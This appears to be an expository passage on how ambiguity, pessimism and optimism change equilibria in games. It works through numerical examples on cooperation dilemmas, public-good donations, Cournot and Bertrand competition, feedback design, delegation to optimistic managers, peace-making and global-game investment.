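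This reasoning is exact for small changes. At a Nash equilibrium, a player who changes her action slightly loses almost nothing, because her original action was already her best. Nearly all of the change in the joint payoff therefore comes from the other player's payoff. Larger changes can have other effects, as the overshooting case below shows.

These joint payoffs are what the players actually receive, which can differ from how they value their prospects. With substitutes and a positive externality, each pessimist receives 1.76, more than the 1.56 she would get in the Nash equilibrium. But she values the situation at only 1.12, halfway between 1.76 and the 0.48 she would get if the other player did nothing. Eichberger and Kelsey regard welfare comparisons based on such valuations as more controversial than comparisons of actual payoffs, because comparing the valuations of people with different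 preferences is much like asking which of two people is happier.

The size of each change also depends on which actions the players consider possible. If the highest action were 2.5 instead of 3, the action under complements with a negative externality would rise from 2 to 2.17 instead of 2.33. The direction stays the same as long as the feared action is more harmful than the Nash action.

Eichberger and Kelsey consider it unrealistic that only the best and the worst outcome get extra weight. Death may be the worst outcome of most decisions, they remark, but people also worry about losing a lot of money. They therefore proved their later results for a wider class of beliefs, in which a player holds a set of probability distributions and values a strategy at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected payoffs over the set.

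### A test for games with two actions

Many discussions of cooperation use games in which each player can only cooperate or defect. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, S the payoff for cooperating against a defector, and P the payoff when both defect. Cooperation helps the other player, so R is greater than S and T is greater than P.

Consider a pure pessimist whose best estimate is that the other player will certainly cooperate. Defection by the other player is the worst case whatever she does, so she values cooperating at (1 − δ)R + δS and defecting at (1 − δ)T + δP. She cooperates if

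(1 − δ)(R − T) + δ(S − P) ≥ 0.

R − T is what she gains by cooperating with a cooperator, and S − P is what she gains by cooperating with a defector. The actions are substitutes if S − P is larger and complements if R − T is larger. Doubt moves weight from R − T to S − P, so it favours cooperation when the actions are substitutes and discourages it when they are complements.

| | R, T, S, P | R − T | S − P | A pessimist who expects cooperation cooperates if |
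|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 9, 8, 0, 7 | 1 | −7 | δ is at most 1/8 |
| Chicken | 6, 7, 3, 0 | −1 | 3 | δ is at least 1/4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 5, 0, 1 | −2 | −1 | never |

In the stag hunt, each hunter would gain 1 by joining a partner who hunts the stag and lose 7 by hunting it alone, so a δ of 1/8 is enough to cancel the gain. Ana can tolerate more doubt, because digging gains her 5 if Ben digs and loses her 5 if he does not. If she expects him to dig, she digs as long as her δ is at most 1/2. Trust breaks down at a lower δ when the loss from misplaced trust is large compared with the gain from cooperating. The entrant's threshold in the entry game has the same form, a gain divided by the sum of that gain and a loss.

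Chicken is a game of substitutes. Two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both brake, each gets 6. If only one brakes, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 7. If neither brakes, they crash and get 0. In each of the pure Nash equilibria, one driver brakes and the other does not, and their payoffs total 10. Once δ is above 1/4 for both drivers, each prefers to brake whatever they expect the other to do, so both brake and the total rises to 12.

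At lower levels of ambiguity, the equilibria in which only one driver brakes remain. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which the drivers have the same beliefs and are indifferent between braking and driving on. Without ambiguity, each must think the other will brake with probability 3/4. With δ = 0.1, this estimate must be 0.83, because a pessimist gives it only 90% of the weight. It reaches 1 when δ is 1/4. Pessimism thus also raises the players' own estimates of how likely braking is.

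In the prisoner's dilemma, T is above R and P is above S, so both gains from cooperating are negative, and so is any weighted average of them. With the payoffs in the table, doubt reduces the advantage of defecting from 2 towards 1 but never removes it. More generally, a strategy that is better against everything the opponent could do is still better when the player's beliefs are ambiguous, a point Eichberger and colleagues use in their analysis of peace-making. Ambiguity about the opponent's action therefore cannot produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

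### When caution goes too far

With substitutes, pessimism moves the players toward the best joint outcome, but it can also move them past it. In the numerical example with k = 0 and b = −0.5, each player's action mildly harms the other. The Nash action is 0.67, which gives a joint payoff of 0.44. The highest possible joint payoff is 0.5, which the players get whenever their actions add up to 1. Pure pessimists reach it when δ is 0.2, because each then chooses 0.5.

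More ambiguity than this reduces the joint payoff again. When δ is 0.375, the players choose 0.33 and are back at the Nash total. When δ is 0.5, they choose 0.2 and get only 0.32, so they would do better with no ambiguity. With k = −2, the same fall to 0.2 raised the joint payoff, because the externality was so harmful that the best joint outcome was for both players to do nothing. Overshooting is therefore most likely where the Nash outcome is already close to the best one and the players are very unsure of each other. For competing firms, Eichberger and colleagues consider it normal for the effects to be too small to cause overshooting.

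Players can overshoot in two-action games too, if one cooperator is enough. Suppose two neighbours notice a burst water main. Each gains 5 if someone reports it, and anyone who calls loses 2. In either pure Nash equilibrium, one of them calls and the total payoff is 8. A pessimist values calling at 3, whatever the other neighbour does. She values leaving it to the other at (1 − δ) × 5, even if she feels sure that the other will call. When δ is above 0.4, both call and the total falls to 6. The outcome-based definition counts this as less cooperation, even though each neighbour has behaved more helpfully.

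### What optimism changes

Some people are optimistic when the odds are unclear. Eichberger and Kelsey suggest that this helps explain why people start businesses, fund speculative research or try to become actors and rock musicians. An optimist gives extra weight to the other player's most helpful action, so ambiguity shifts an optimist's choice in the opposite direction from a pessimist's. The table gives the equilibrium action in the four cases when δ is 0.5 and both players have the same α.

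| | No ambiguity | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, positive externality | 2 | 1.33 | 1.83 | 2.33 |
| Substitutes, positive externality | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Complements, negative externality | 2 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 1.33 |
| Substitutes, negative externality | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Pure optimists (α = 1) cooperate more than in the Nash equilibrium when actions are complements and less when they are substitutes, the opposite of pure pessimists. In the game of chicken, two optimistic drivers may both drive on and crash because each hopes the other will brake. Both driving on is the only equilibrium if δα is above 3/4.

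The general result does not always apply, as the column for α = 0.5 shows. There, the action is below the Nash level in all four cases, whether the actions are complements or substitutes. This means less cooperation if the externality is positive and more if it is negative. When the best and worst cases both get extra weight, the direction depends on whether their average is above or below the Nash action.

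With a positive externality, this average is 3α in the example. When players' actions are substitutes, ambiguity raises cooperation only if 3α is below 0.67, which means α must be below about 0.22. When they are complements, ambiguity lowers cooperation as long as α is below 0.67. The claim that ambiguity has opposite effects under complements and substitutes therefore applies to players who are mostly pessimistic. It is safer to say that, at a given level of ambiguity, more pessimism increases cooperation under substitutes and reduces it under complements, apart from overshooting and complications when the players differ.

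### How strong doubt leaves one equilibrium

Games of strategic complements, such as the stag hunt and the ditch game, often have several Nash equilibria. Enough ambiguity leaves only one. A player who trusts her estimate of the other player's action less also reacts less when that estimate changes, so her best response depends less on what the other player does. In the numerical example, raising t by 1 changes the best response by b without ambiguity and by (1 − δ)b with it. As ambiguity increases, the two players' best-response curves flatten until they can cross only once.

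Eichberger and colleagues proved this for two-player games in which each player chooses a number from an interval, payoffs are strictly concave in the player's own action, and externalities are either always positive or always negative. The result applies to both substitutes and complements. Their proof also shows that only one player needs a large δ, since one nearly flat curve rules out a second crossing. The 2002 paper also had a uniqueness result, but it required a more restrictive assumption.

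The players' attitude to ambiguity determines which equilibrium remains. With complements and positive externalities, a large enough δα leaves a single equilibrium above the highest Nash equilibrium, and a large enough δ(1 − α) leaves one below the lowest. In games with only a few actions, there may be no higher or lower action to move to, so the remaining equilibrium can be one of the original ones. In the stag hunt, pure pessimists both hunt hares if δ is above 1/8, and both hunters go after the stag if δα is above 7/8.

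In *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, Eichberger and Kelsey therefore separate two effects that the 2002 model combined. More ambiguity reduces a set of equilibria to one, while more pessimism lowers the equilibria if there are positive externalities and complements. This second result applies to the highest and lowest equilibria, but one in between can move up. The stag hunt, for example, has an equilibrium in which both hunters are indifferent between stag and hares. To be indifferent, each must put a probability of 7/8 on the other hunting the stag if there is no ambiguity, and a higher probability if they are pessimists.

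### Players who differ

So far, both players have had the same payoffs and the same attitude to ambiguity, but neither condition is necessary with complements. Eichberger and Kelsey proved that if externalities are positive and even one player becomes more pessimistic, every player's action in the highest and lowest equilibria falls or stays the same. This result doesn't require concave payoffs either.

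In the numerical case with b = 0.5 and k = 2, suppose that only one player is a pessimist with δ = 0.5 and the other faces no ambiguity. The pessimist chooses 1.43. The other player knows that the pessimist will do less, and so chooses 1.71 instead of 2. One player's pessimism therefore makes both less cooperative, and the joint payoff falls from 12 to 9.39.

For substitutes, there is no general result unless the game is symmetric. Eichberger and colleagues explain that pessimism raises each player's best response when externalities are positive, but the equilibrium depends on how far one player's response shifts relative to the other's. With b = −0.5, k = 2 and the same single pessimist, the pessimist's action rises from 0.67 to 0.86, and the other player responds by cutting back from 0.67 to 0.57. The joint payoff rises slightly, from 3.11 to 3.27, but the pessimist's payoff falls from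 1.56 to 1.39 while the other player's rises to 1.88.

Unequal stakes can lower even the joint payoff. Suppose the pessimist has a k of 6, so the other player's action is especially valuable to her, while the other player still has a k of 2. Their actions are the same as before because k does not affect the best responses. But the pessimist now loses more from the other player's cutback than her extra effort adds, so the joint payoff falls from 5.78 to 5.55.

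Chicken has a simpler version of the problem. If only one driver is a pessimist with a δ above 1/4, that driver brakes and the other, who expects this, drives on. Their payoffs total 10, as in the pure Nash equilibria, and the pessimist always gets the smaller share.

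## Strategic substitutes: public goods and Cournot competition

When actions are strategic substitutes, a player who fears the worst from others tends to act in a way that helps them. The two standard applications are voluntary donations and competition between firms over output. In both, the effect lasts only as long as the players stay unsure of each other, so it may fade among people who deal with each other for years, since they ought to learn what to expect.

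### Giving when others might not

A public good is something everyone in a group can use whether or not they paid for it, such as a footbridge. Suppose a village is collecting money to build one. The first pound in the fund is worth £2 to each villager, and each further pound is worth a penny less than the one before. A villager paying for it by herself would give £100, because any further pound would be worth no more than £1 to her.

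In a Nash equilibrium, ten villagers also give £100 in total. Once the fund holds £100, nobody has a reason to add to it, although the next pound would cost one person £1 and bring the ten of them almost £10. The best total for the group is £190. Bailey, Eichberger and Kelsey (2004) point out in *Ambiguity and Public Good Provision in Large Societies* that the standard theory implies ten million people would provide no more than one person on a desert island would. That is hard to reconcile with the public broadcasters that large cities support through donations.

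Eichberger and Kelsey suggested in 2002 that people give more to public goods than the theory predicts because they are unsure what others will give. Donations are strategic substitutes, since a pound does less good the more the fund already holds. A donor whose uncertainty makes her pessimistic about others' donations therefore gives more herself.

If two villagers are pure pessimists with δ = 0.5, each expects the other to give the same amount as she does, m, but puts half the weight on the other giving nothing. Her last pound is worth 2 − 0.02m if the other gives and 2 − 0.01m if not, which averages 2 − 0.015m. She stops giving when this falls to 1, at about £67. The total rises from £100 without ambiguity to £133, and the best total for two people is £150.

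Ambiguity also determines how much each villager pays. Without it, any division of the £100 is an equilibrium, even one in which a single villager pays everything, because one villager's pound is a perfect substitute for another's. But a pessimist facing ambiguity is surer of her own contribution than of her neighbour's. Bailey and colleagues prove that with any ambiguity at all, their model has only one equilibrium, in which everyone gives the same amount.

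### Why large groups can give more

With more than two donors, the theory needs an assumption about how a donor's doubts about the others combine. Bailey and colleagues assume that each donor thinks the others act independently. If δ is 0.5 and there are two other donors, she puts a weight of 1/4 on both giving, 1/2 on exactly one giving and 1/4 on neither giving. If she instead put 1/2 on both and 1/2 on neither, she would be certain that one would give only if the other did. Bailey and colleagues find that odd unless she suspects them of coordinating.

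The table gives the total donation in pounds for different numbers of villagers.

| Villagers | Total at δ = 0 | Total at δ = 0.2 | Total at δ = 0.5 | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 111 | 133 | 150 |
| 10 | 100 | 122 | 182 | 190 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 198 | 199 |

Each person still gives less as the village grows, with the individual gift falling from £100 to £67, £18 and £2 at δ = 0.5. But the gift falls more slowly than the number of donors rises, because a larger share of the fund comes from other people and is therefore in doubt. In a very large group, the doubts about individual donors average out, and each donor in effect counts on a fraction 1 − δ of the total. She stops giving when that fraction equals what she would have given alone, so the total approaches the lone donor's gift divided by 1 − δ, which is twice that gift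 at δ = 0.5. This limit holds for any benefit with diminishing returns.

Bailey and colleagues show that the total rises steadily towards the limit for many common benefit functions, including the quadratic one used here, but they also found a counterexample in which the benefit of each extra pound falls exponentially. Suppose each pound is worth about a tenth less than the one before and a lone donor would still give £100. The first pounds must then be enormously valuable, so even a small weight on the possibility that nobody else gives has a large effect. At δ = 0.5, the total rises to about £415 with eight donors and then falls towards £200 as the chance of being the only donor becomes negligible.

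In that example, the best total for eight people is £121, so fear makes them give far too much. The villagers can also give too much. With δ = 0.8, ten of them would give £357, although the fund does no further good beyond £200.

Bailey and colleagues expect ambiguity to matter most for one-off appeals where a shortfall would be especially bad, such as disaster relief or a campaign to keep a painting in the country. They note that such appeals often stress how uncertain the outcome is. The usual explanation for generous giving is altruism, and experiments are needed to distinguish its effect from that of ambiguity. Pessimism can also arise without ambiguity. Donors who overestimate the chance that their neighbours care little about the bridge will expect small gifts and give more themselves.

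### Two firms that fear a glut

In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and total output determines the price. In the two-firm model of Eichberger and colleagues, for example, the price is 1 minus total output, but it cannot fall below zero. Suppose that each unit now costs 0.1 to make instead of nothing. The worst case for a firm is that its rival produces so much that the price drops to zero, so the firm loses 0.1 on every unit.

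A pure pessimist who expects the rival to produce x₂ values an output of x at

(1 − δ) × x(1 − x − x₂) − 0.1x.

The revenue shrinks by the factor 1 − δ, while the cost stays the same because the firm has to pay it in every case. The firm therefore chooses the same output as a confident firm with a unit cost of 0.1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.5, it behaves as if each unit cost 0.2. When both firms are like this, each produces

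x = (1 − 0.1/(1 − δ))/3.

The table shows what happens to the two firms as δ rises. Customers' surplus is the most customers would have paid for the goods minus what they actually pay.

| | Output per firm | Price | Joint profit | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 (Nash) | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| δ = 0.25 | 0.289 | 0.422 | 0.186 | 0.167 |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.196 | 0.142 |
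| δ = 0.69 (collusive output) | 0.225 | 0.550 | 0.203 | 0.101 |
| δ = 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.189 | 0.056 |

As δ rises from 0 to 0.5, the firms gain about 0.016 in total and their customers lose about 0.038. At δ = 0.69, the firms produce the cartel output without any agreement, and at higher values of δ they produce less than the cartel would.

The size of the effect depends on production costs. If production were free, a firm would earn nothing in the worst case, where the price is zero, however much it produced. The worst case would therefore give it no reason to produce less, and output would stay at 1/3 for every δ below 1. Costs also determine how much optimism is needed to reverse the result. With a unit cost of 0.1, more ambiguity lowers output if α is below 0.25 and raises it if α is above that.

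Output depends little on the exact worst case, so the result holds even if, as a sceptic might object, no real firm fears a rival large enough to drive the price to zero. If each firm feared only that its rival would produce 0.5, output at δ = 0.5 would be 0.260, slightly lower than the 0.267 in the table. Output would be lower because a smaller glut would leave the price above zero, so the firm could still support the price by holding back its own output.

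### What repeated play can and cannot teach

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2012), in *Selfconfirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, argue that some uncertainty can survive any amount of experience. Even after two firms have competed for twenty years, then, δ may not shrink to zero and the outcome may not return to Nash equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the concept they use, everyone plays a best response to beliefs that fit all the evidence they have collected. Those beliefs can still be wrong about things the players never see, and what they see depends on what they do.

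In one of their examples, a player meets a new opponent from a large population each time. She can take a safe payoff of, say, 1.2, or play one of two games in which she tries to match the opponent's choice of heads or tails. In the low-stakes game, she gets 2 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. In the high-stakes game, she gets 4 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. In equilibrium, opponents choose heads half the time, so her average payoff is 1.5 in the low-stakes game and 2 in the high-stakes game.

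A player who does not mind ambiguity will end up in the high-stakes game. But a player who has always chosen the low-stakes game knows from experience that it pays 1.5 and knows nothing about how people play the high-stakes one, so she stays if she is sufficiently averse to ambiguity. An extreme pessimist may keep taking the safe 1.2 forever, because she has learned nothing about either game and fears payoffs of 1 and 0. Battigalli and colleagues call this a kind of status quo bias and prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as players become more averse to ambiguity. The bias shrinks considerably if players can commit to a coin toss, which guarantees an average of 2 in the high-stakes game whatever the opponents do.

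This only partly answers the objection. The main results of Battigalli and colleagues assume that players observe their own payoffs, so experience leaves doubt only about strategies they have not tried. In the duopoly above, a firm that knows the demand curve can work out its rival's output from the market price, and then what every other choice would have earned. The only self-confirming equilibrium is therefore the Nash equilibrium. Ambiguity can last in such a market only if something hides the rival's behaviour. For example, demand might shift unpredictably, so that a low price could mean either weak demand or higher output from the rival.

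### How much people should be told

Koessler and Pahlke (2025), in *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*, ask what someone who controls the players' information should reveal. Their examples include platforms such as Wikipedia, where volunteers have only a rough idea of how many others are contributing. Each person plays once and relies on a summary of how people in each role have played in the past. She considers every pattern of behaviour that fits the summary and chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff. If the resulting behaviour produces the same summary, Koessler and Pahlke call it a maxmin self-confirming equilibrium. When the summary is a complete record of past play, this is a Nash equilibrium.

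They illustrate the idea with a version of the volunteer's dilemma. Ten people would each gain 1 from a task, and volunteering costs 1/3. Each volunteer independently succeeds with probability 1/2, and one success is enough for everyone. The first volunteer raises the chance of success by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and the third by 1/8. Only the first increase is larger than 1/3, so the pure Nash equilibria have one volunteer, although the group would do best with four.

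Suppose four of ten people volunteer, and the organiser tells everyone only whether at least one person did. Each volunteer has to consider that she may have been the only one, in which case her effort adds 1/2, so she volunteers again. The other six know that someone is volunteering, and in their worst case it is just one person. Another volunteer would then add only 1/4, so they stay out.

| What people learn | Volunteers | Joint payoff |
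|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 4.7 |
| Whether anyone volunteered | 4 (one of several equilibria) | 8.0 |
| Nothing | 10 | 6.7 |

People rely on each other too much when they have full information. With no information, all ten volunteer because each fears that nobody else will help, and most of the effort is wasted. A limited report can do better than either because those who should stay out no longer fear that nobody is helping, while those who should help still do. However, the same report is consistent with any number of volunteers from one to ten, so the organiser cannot count on getting four.

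Koessler and Pahlke can remove this uncertainty in some cases. If one volunteer is enough, as with the neighbours and the burst water main, the organiser can report whether nobody, exactly one person, or more than one person was certain to call. Exactly one person then calls in every equilibrium. Two people could not both keep calling, because each would learn that the other was calling anyway and would stop.

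Withholding information fails in a different way when small efforts achieve little on their own. Suppose six neighbours can build a flood wall. The chance that it holds is 5% with one helper, 25% with two, 65% with three, 85% with four, 95% with five and 100% with six. A dry street is worth 1 to each neighbour, and helping costs 0.15. If they know how many others help, four help, since a fifth would add only 0.10 (there is also a Nash equilibrium in which nobody helps). If they know nothing about what the others do, nobody helps, because each fears being the only helper and adding just 0.05. If they learn only that at least four people usually help, all six can help, because each fears that only three others will turn up, in which case her own effort would add 0.20.

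Koessler and Pahlke find the same pattern when people choose how much to contribute and the benefits rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Partial information can then lead to full contribution, which is best for the group in their model. The general advice against silence does not apply if returns diminish from the first contribution, as in the footbridge example. In that case, hiding more information never lowers contributions, so giving no feedback produces contributions at least as high as any feedback would.

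The same method can support a cartel. If the two firms above learn only that each of them produces between 0 and 0.45, each fears that its rival will produce 0.45, and its best response is 0.225, the collusive level. This is the only equilibrium with that feedback. Koessler and Pahlke also show that no feedback can produce a symmetric equilibrium that is better for customers than the Nash equilibrium. A trade association that publishes output figures in broad bands could therefore help its members and harm their customers, if the firms are pessimistic enough and cannot deduce each other's exact output from prices.

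That proviso applies to most of these results. Koessler and Pahlke generally do not assume that people learn from their own payoffs, which is reasonable if each person plays only once. Someone who volunteered many times could estimate the number of helpers from how often the task succeeded. Experience would not help in the water main example, because a second call has no noticeable effect and nobody finds out that it was unnecessary.

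Two other assumptions matter. People in the model consider only past records, not what others would sensibly do. They are also extremely pessimistic, although in several examples the result survives some optimism. For instance, four people will still volunteer with an α of up to 8/21, or about 0.38, if each knows what the six others do and nothing about the other volunteers.

### Why owners hire optimists

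Pessimists might not persist even if ambiguity does, because a confident rival produces more when a lone pessimist produces less. In the duopoly, a single pessimist with δ = 0.5 earns 0.078 instead of 0.090, while the rival's profit rises to 0.111.

A firm can exploit this reaction by employing an optimist. Eichberger and colleagues consider an owner who has no doubts about what the rival will do but can choose a manager who does. An optimistic manager expects the rival to produce little and so plans a large output. A rival who knows this will produce less. In the duopoly above, the best output the owner could commit to is 0.45, and the rival responds with 0.225. The owner's firm then earns 0.101 instead of 0.090, and the rival's profit falls to 0.051.

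To reach an output of 0.45, the manager must have both δ = 1 and α = 1, and so act as if the rival were certain to produce nothing. Eichberger and colleagues' formula implies that a manager who perceives less ambiguity should be more optimistic, although they remark the opposite. With δ below 1, even a complete optimist produces less than the ideal amount, but the owner still gains. A manager with δ = 0.5 and α = 1 produces 0.386 and earns the firm 0.099. Eichberger and colleagues add that an optimist is cheaper to hire, because someone who expects a large profit will accept a smaller share of it.

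Optimism also helps the owner under Bertrand competition, where firms set prices. This is unusual, because results for Cournot competition tend to reverse when firms set prices. A firm benefits when its rival's price is high, so an optimistic manager charges more, and the rival then raises its price too. Suppose production is free and each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. In the Nash equilibrium, both charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. If one owner appoints a manager optimistic enough to charge 0.714, the rival raises its price to 0.679. The first firm then earns 0.446 and the rival 0.460.

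Eichberger and colleagues prove their result for one delegating firm in the Cournot case and argue the Bertrand case more briefly. If both owners in the Cournot duopoly hired complete optimists with δ = 1, each firm would produce 0.45 and the price would fall to the unit cost of 0.1, so neither would make a profit.

### Who survives comparison with others

In the Bertrand example, the optimist's rival gains more than the optimist does. This does not matter to an owner who wants the highest profit, but it does if survival depends on doing better than others. Schipper (2020) studies the second case in *The Evolutionary Stability of Optimism, Pessimism, and Complete Ignorance*. Players choose according to their own attitude to ambiguity, but their success depends on the payoffs they actually receive. An attitude is stable if, when everyone has it, a newcomer with a different attitude does not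 earn a higher payoff than the others. Schipper's motivation is that people copy those who do well, so attitudes can spread without biological inheritance.

He finds that optimism is stable in a broad class of games with strategic substitutes (submodular games), and that extreme pessimism is stable in a class with strategic complements (supermodular games). In both cases, his theorems combine the attitude with δ = 1, which he calls complete ignorance. A player with δ = 1 ignores what the others are doing, which gives her commitment power because their actions can't make her back down. Complete ignorance is sufficient for these results but not always necessary.

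His main example for substitutes is a Cournot duopoly with a price of 100 minus total output and a cost of half the square of a firm's own output. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 25 and earn 937.5. A complete optimist with δ = 1 produces 33.3, and a rival who responds rationally cuts back to 22.2. The optimist's profit falls slightly, to 926, but the rival's falls to 741. An owner interested only in profit would therefore choose a more moderate optimist, who would produce about 28.6, but the complete optimist wins by Schipper's test. If both firms are complete optimists, each earns only 556.

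For complements, one of his examples is a joint project between two players who each contribute between 0 and 1. Each receives a quarter of the square of their total contribution and pays half of her own contribution. If both contribute 1, each gets 0.5, and if neither contributes, both get 0. Since they share the benefit equally, whoever contributes less does better than the other. A pessimist who contributes nothing therefore never gets less than the other player, even though both would be better off if each contributed 1.

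Delegation and evolution thus both favor optimists when actions are substitutes, because producing more raises the firm's own profit, at least up to a point, and lowers its rival's. They favor different types when actions are complements, because the optimist's boldness helps her but helps the other player more. Schipper's theorem for complements does not cover the Bertrand example, since it assumes that the highest and lowest actions are both equilibria. The example still shows why an owner might hire an optimist whom a contest based on relative profits would eliminate.

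Selection by relative payoffs therefore favors the less cooperative attitude in both classes of games. This is a serious concern when players are judged against each other, as managers are when their pay depends on outperforming a rival. It matters much less for donors to a disaster appeal, who rarely find out what anyone else gave.

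## Strategic complements: price competition, peace-making and joint investment

Ambiguity aversion raises firms' joint profit when they compete on output but lowers it when they compete on price. Prices are strategic complements, so a firm that fears its rival will set a low price lowers its own. The harm is greater in peace talks and joint investments, which have both a good and a bad equilibrium. With enough ambiguity, only the bad one remains.

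### Firms that fear a price cut

Eichberger and colleagues consider two firms whose products are similar but not identical, such as two brands of coffee. In one of their examples, the first firm sells 2 + p₂ − 2p₁ units, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ its rival's, and the rival's demand has the same form. Suppose each unit costs 0.5 to make. The worst case for a firm is that its rival cuts its price to 0.5. If both firms are pure pessimists (α = 0) with the same δ, the equilibrium price is

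p = (3 + 0.5δ)/(3 + δ).

| | Price | Joint profit | Customers' gain compared with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 (Nash) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| δ = 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| δ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Highest joint profit | 1.25 | 1.13 | −0.44 |

Pessimism therefore makes the firms compete harder. A firm cares about its rival's price only because that price affects its own sales, so a firm that fears a price cut by its rival expects weak demand and charges less. The price stays well above cost even at δ = 1, because each brand has customers who prefer it, and not all of them would leave for a cheaper rival.

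If only one firm is a pessimist, with δ = 0.5, it charges 0.94 and its confident rival responds with 0.98. The pessimist earns 0.48 and the rival 0.47, both less than the 0.50 each would earn in the Nash equilibrium. The pessimist loses less because it undercuts its rival, which fits Schipper's finding that a contest over relative payoffs can favour pessimists when actions are complements.

Optimism can reverse the effect, but only if it is strong. If the best case is a rival's price of 1.2, ambiguity raises prices only when α is above 0.71. The threshold is this high because the Nash price of 1.00 is much closer to the best case than to the worst.

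### Two sides that might make peace

Eichberger and colleagues also apply their theory to a conflict between two parties. Each side i chooses a peace-making effort sᵢ between 0 and 1. If both make full effort, there is peace, and each side gets a benefit of 1. Otherwise, each gets ε(s₁ + s₂)², where ε is between 0 and 1/4. Effort sᵢ reduces side i's payoff by csᵢ, for instance because its leaders face political pressure or threats from extremists in their own camp.

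With ε = 0.1, the benefit is almost 0.4 when both sides make nearly full effort and jumps to 1 when both go all the way. The jump stands for the difference between peace and a war of very low intensity. It also means that half measures never pay. Suppose c is 0.4 and the other side makes full effort. A side then gets 0.1 from doing nothing, 0.025 from half effort and 0.6 from full effort. The choice is effectively between all and nothing:

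| | Other side: full effort | Other side: no effort |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 0.6, 0.6 | −0.3, 0.1 |
| No effort | 0.1, −0.3 | 0, 0 |

Without ambiguity, the outcome depends on the cost c. If c is below ε, full effort is best whatever the other side does, and if c is above 1 − ε, making no effort is best. Ambiguity does not change either result. When c lies between ε and 1 − ε, as it does here, both full peace and no effort are equilibria. Eichberger and colleagues think this case best fits conflicts such as those in Northern Ireland and the Middle East, where most people seemed to want peace if it could be had.

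Now suppose that each side expects full effort from the other but is a pure pessimist. Joining the other side's effort gains it 0.5, and making the effort alone loses it 0.3. Full effort is therefore better than none by

(1 − δ) × 0.5 − δ × 0.3 = 0.5 − 0.8δ,

so peace remains an equilibrium only while δ is at most 0.625. For other values of ε and c in the middle case, the limit is (1 − c − ε)/(1 − 2ε). (The proof in Eichberger and colleagues' appendix leaves out the jump to 1 when a side expects full effort from the other, so its formula gives a different limit.)

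When δ is above the limit, a side makes no effort even if its best estimate is that the other will do everything it can. One such side is enough to end the process, because the other does better to give up too once it expects no effort in return. Threats from extremists make the process more fragile even if they do not change what anyone wants. If they raise c from 0.4 to 0.6, peace is still worth having, with a value of 0.4 to each side, but the limit on δ falls from 0.625 to 0.375.

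### When hope is enough

If the two sides are not pure pessimists, full effort remains an equilibrium as long as δ(1 − α), the extra weight on the worst case, is at most 0.625. Zero effort remains an equilibrium as long as δα, the extra weight on the best case, is at most 0.375.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.3 | both | both | both |
| δ = 0.8 | no effort only | both | full effort only |

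The sides' expectations of each other decide the outcome at δ = 0.3, but their attitude to ambiguity can decide it at δ = 0.8. An even split between hope and fear is enough for peace here, because the gain from joining the other side in making peace is larger than the loss from making peace alone.

In an earlier version of the paper, Eichberger and colleagues quote Garret FitzGerald, a former Irish prime minister, on the Northern Ireland peace process. He complained in 2003 that everything about the process had been ambiguous, including the meaning of the ceasefire and the commitment to give up weapons, but he believed that the violence would not have been about to end without this ambiguity. FitzGerald mostly meant vague commitments rather than unknown probabilities, but vague commitments can still leave each side unsure what the other will do. The model shows how that uncertainty could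 help hopeful leaders and hurt fearful ones. His remark illustrates the model but is weak evidence for it, because nobody measured how hopeful the leaders were.

### Investing on news of unknown quality

So far, players have been unsure about each other's strategies, but they may instead be unsure about the world, for example whether a project is any good. Economists study this with global games, in which each player receives a slightly different private signal about the state of the world and then decides whether to join a common action. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) shows how ambiguity about the state creates ambiguity about what others will do. The version published in *Games and Economic Behavior* (Ui, 2025) reports the same main results.

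In Ui's opening example, a very large number of people can each invest in a project. The project is good or bad with equal probability, and it succeeds only if it is good and more than two thirds of the people invest. An investor gains 2 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, while someone who stays out gets 0. If people have no further information, there is one equilibrium in which everyone invests and another in which nobody does.

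Each person now receives private news, good or bad, which is correct with probability p. They know only that p is somewhere between 1/2 (worthless news) and 1 (perfect news). They work out what their news implies under each possible p and judge investing by the worst result, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. The only equilibrium is then that nobody invests:

- Someone with bad news fears that the news is perfect, in which case the project will certainly fail. That person stays out even if everyone else invests.
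- Someone with good news fears that the news is worthless, in which case half of the others have bad news and will stay out. Too few people are then left for the project to succeed.

The two people have opposite fears about the same number. Those with good news know exactly how the others will respond to each kind of news, but not how many have received each kind.

Everyone's news has the same quality, p, but the players don't know what it is. If p were known to be at most 2/3, there would be an equilibrium in which everyone invests. If p were known to be higher, there would be one in which everyone with good news invests. Not knowing whether p is above 2/3 is enough to rule out both equilibria.

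| What people know about p | Highest investment in any equilibrium |
|---|---|
| It is 0.65 | Everyone |
| It is 0.70 | Everyone with good news |
| It is between 0.65 and 0.70 | Nobody |

Ui states that the collapse also occurs when the lowest possible p is as high as 0.79, provided that the highest is above 2/3. The 0.79 figure averages the share of people with bad news over good and bad projects. But only a good project can succeed, and if p is 0.75 or more, at least three quarters of people would have good news about it, which is enough for it to succeed. The lowest possible p therefore has to be 2/3 or less for the collapse to occur.

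### Poor news and doubtful news

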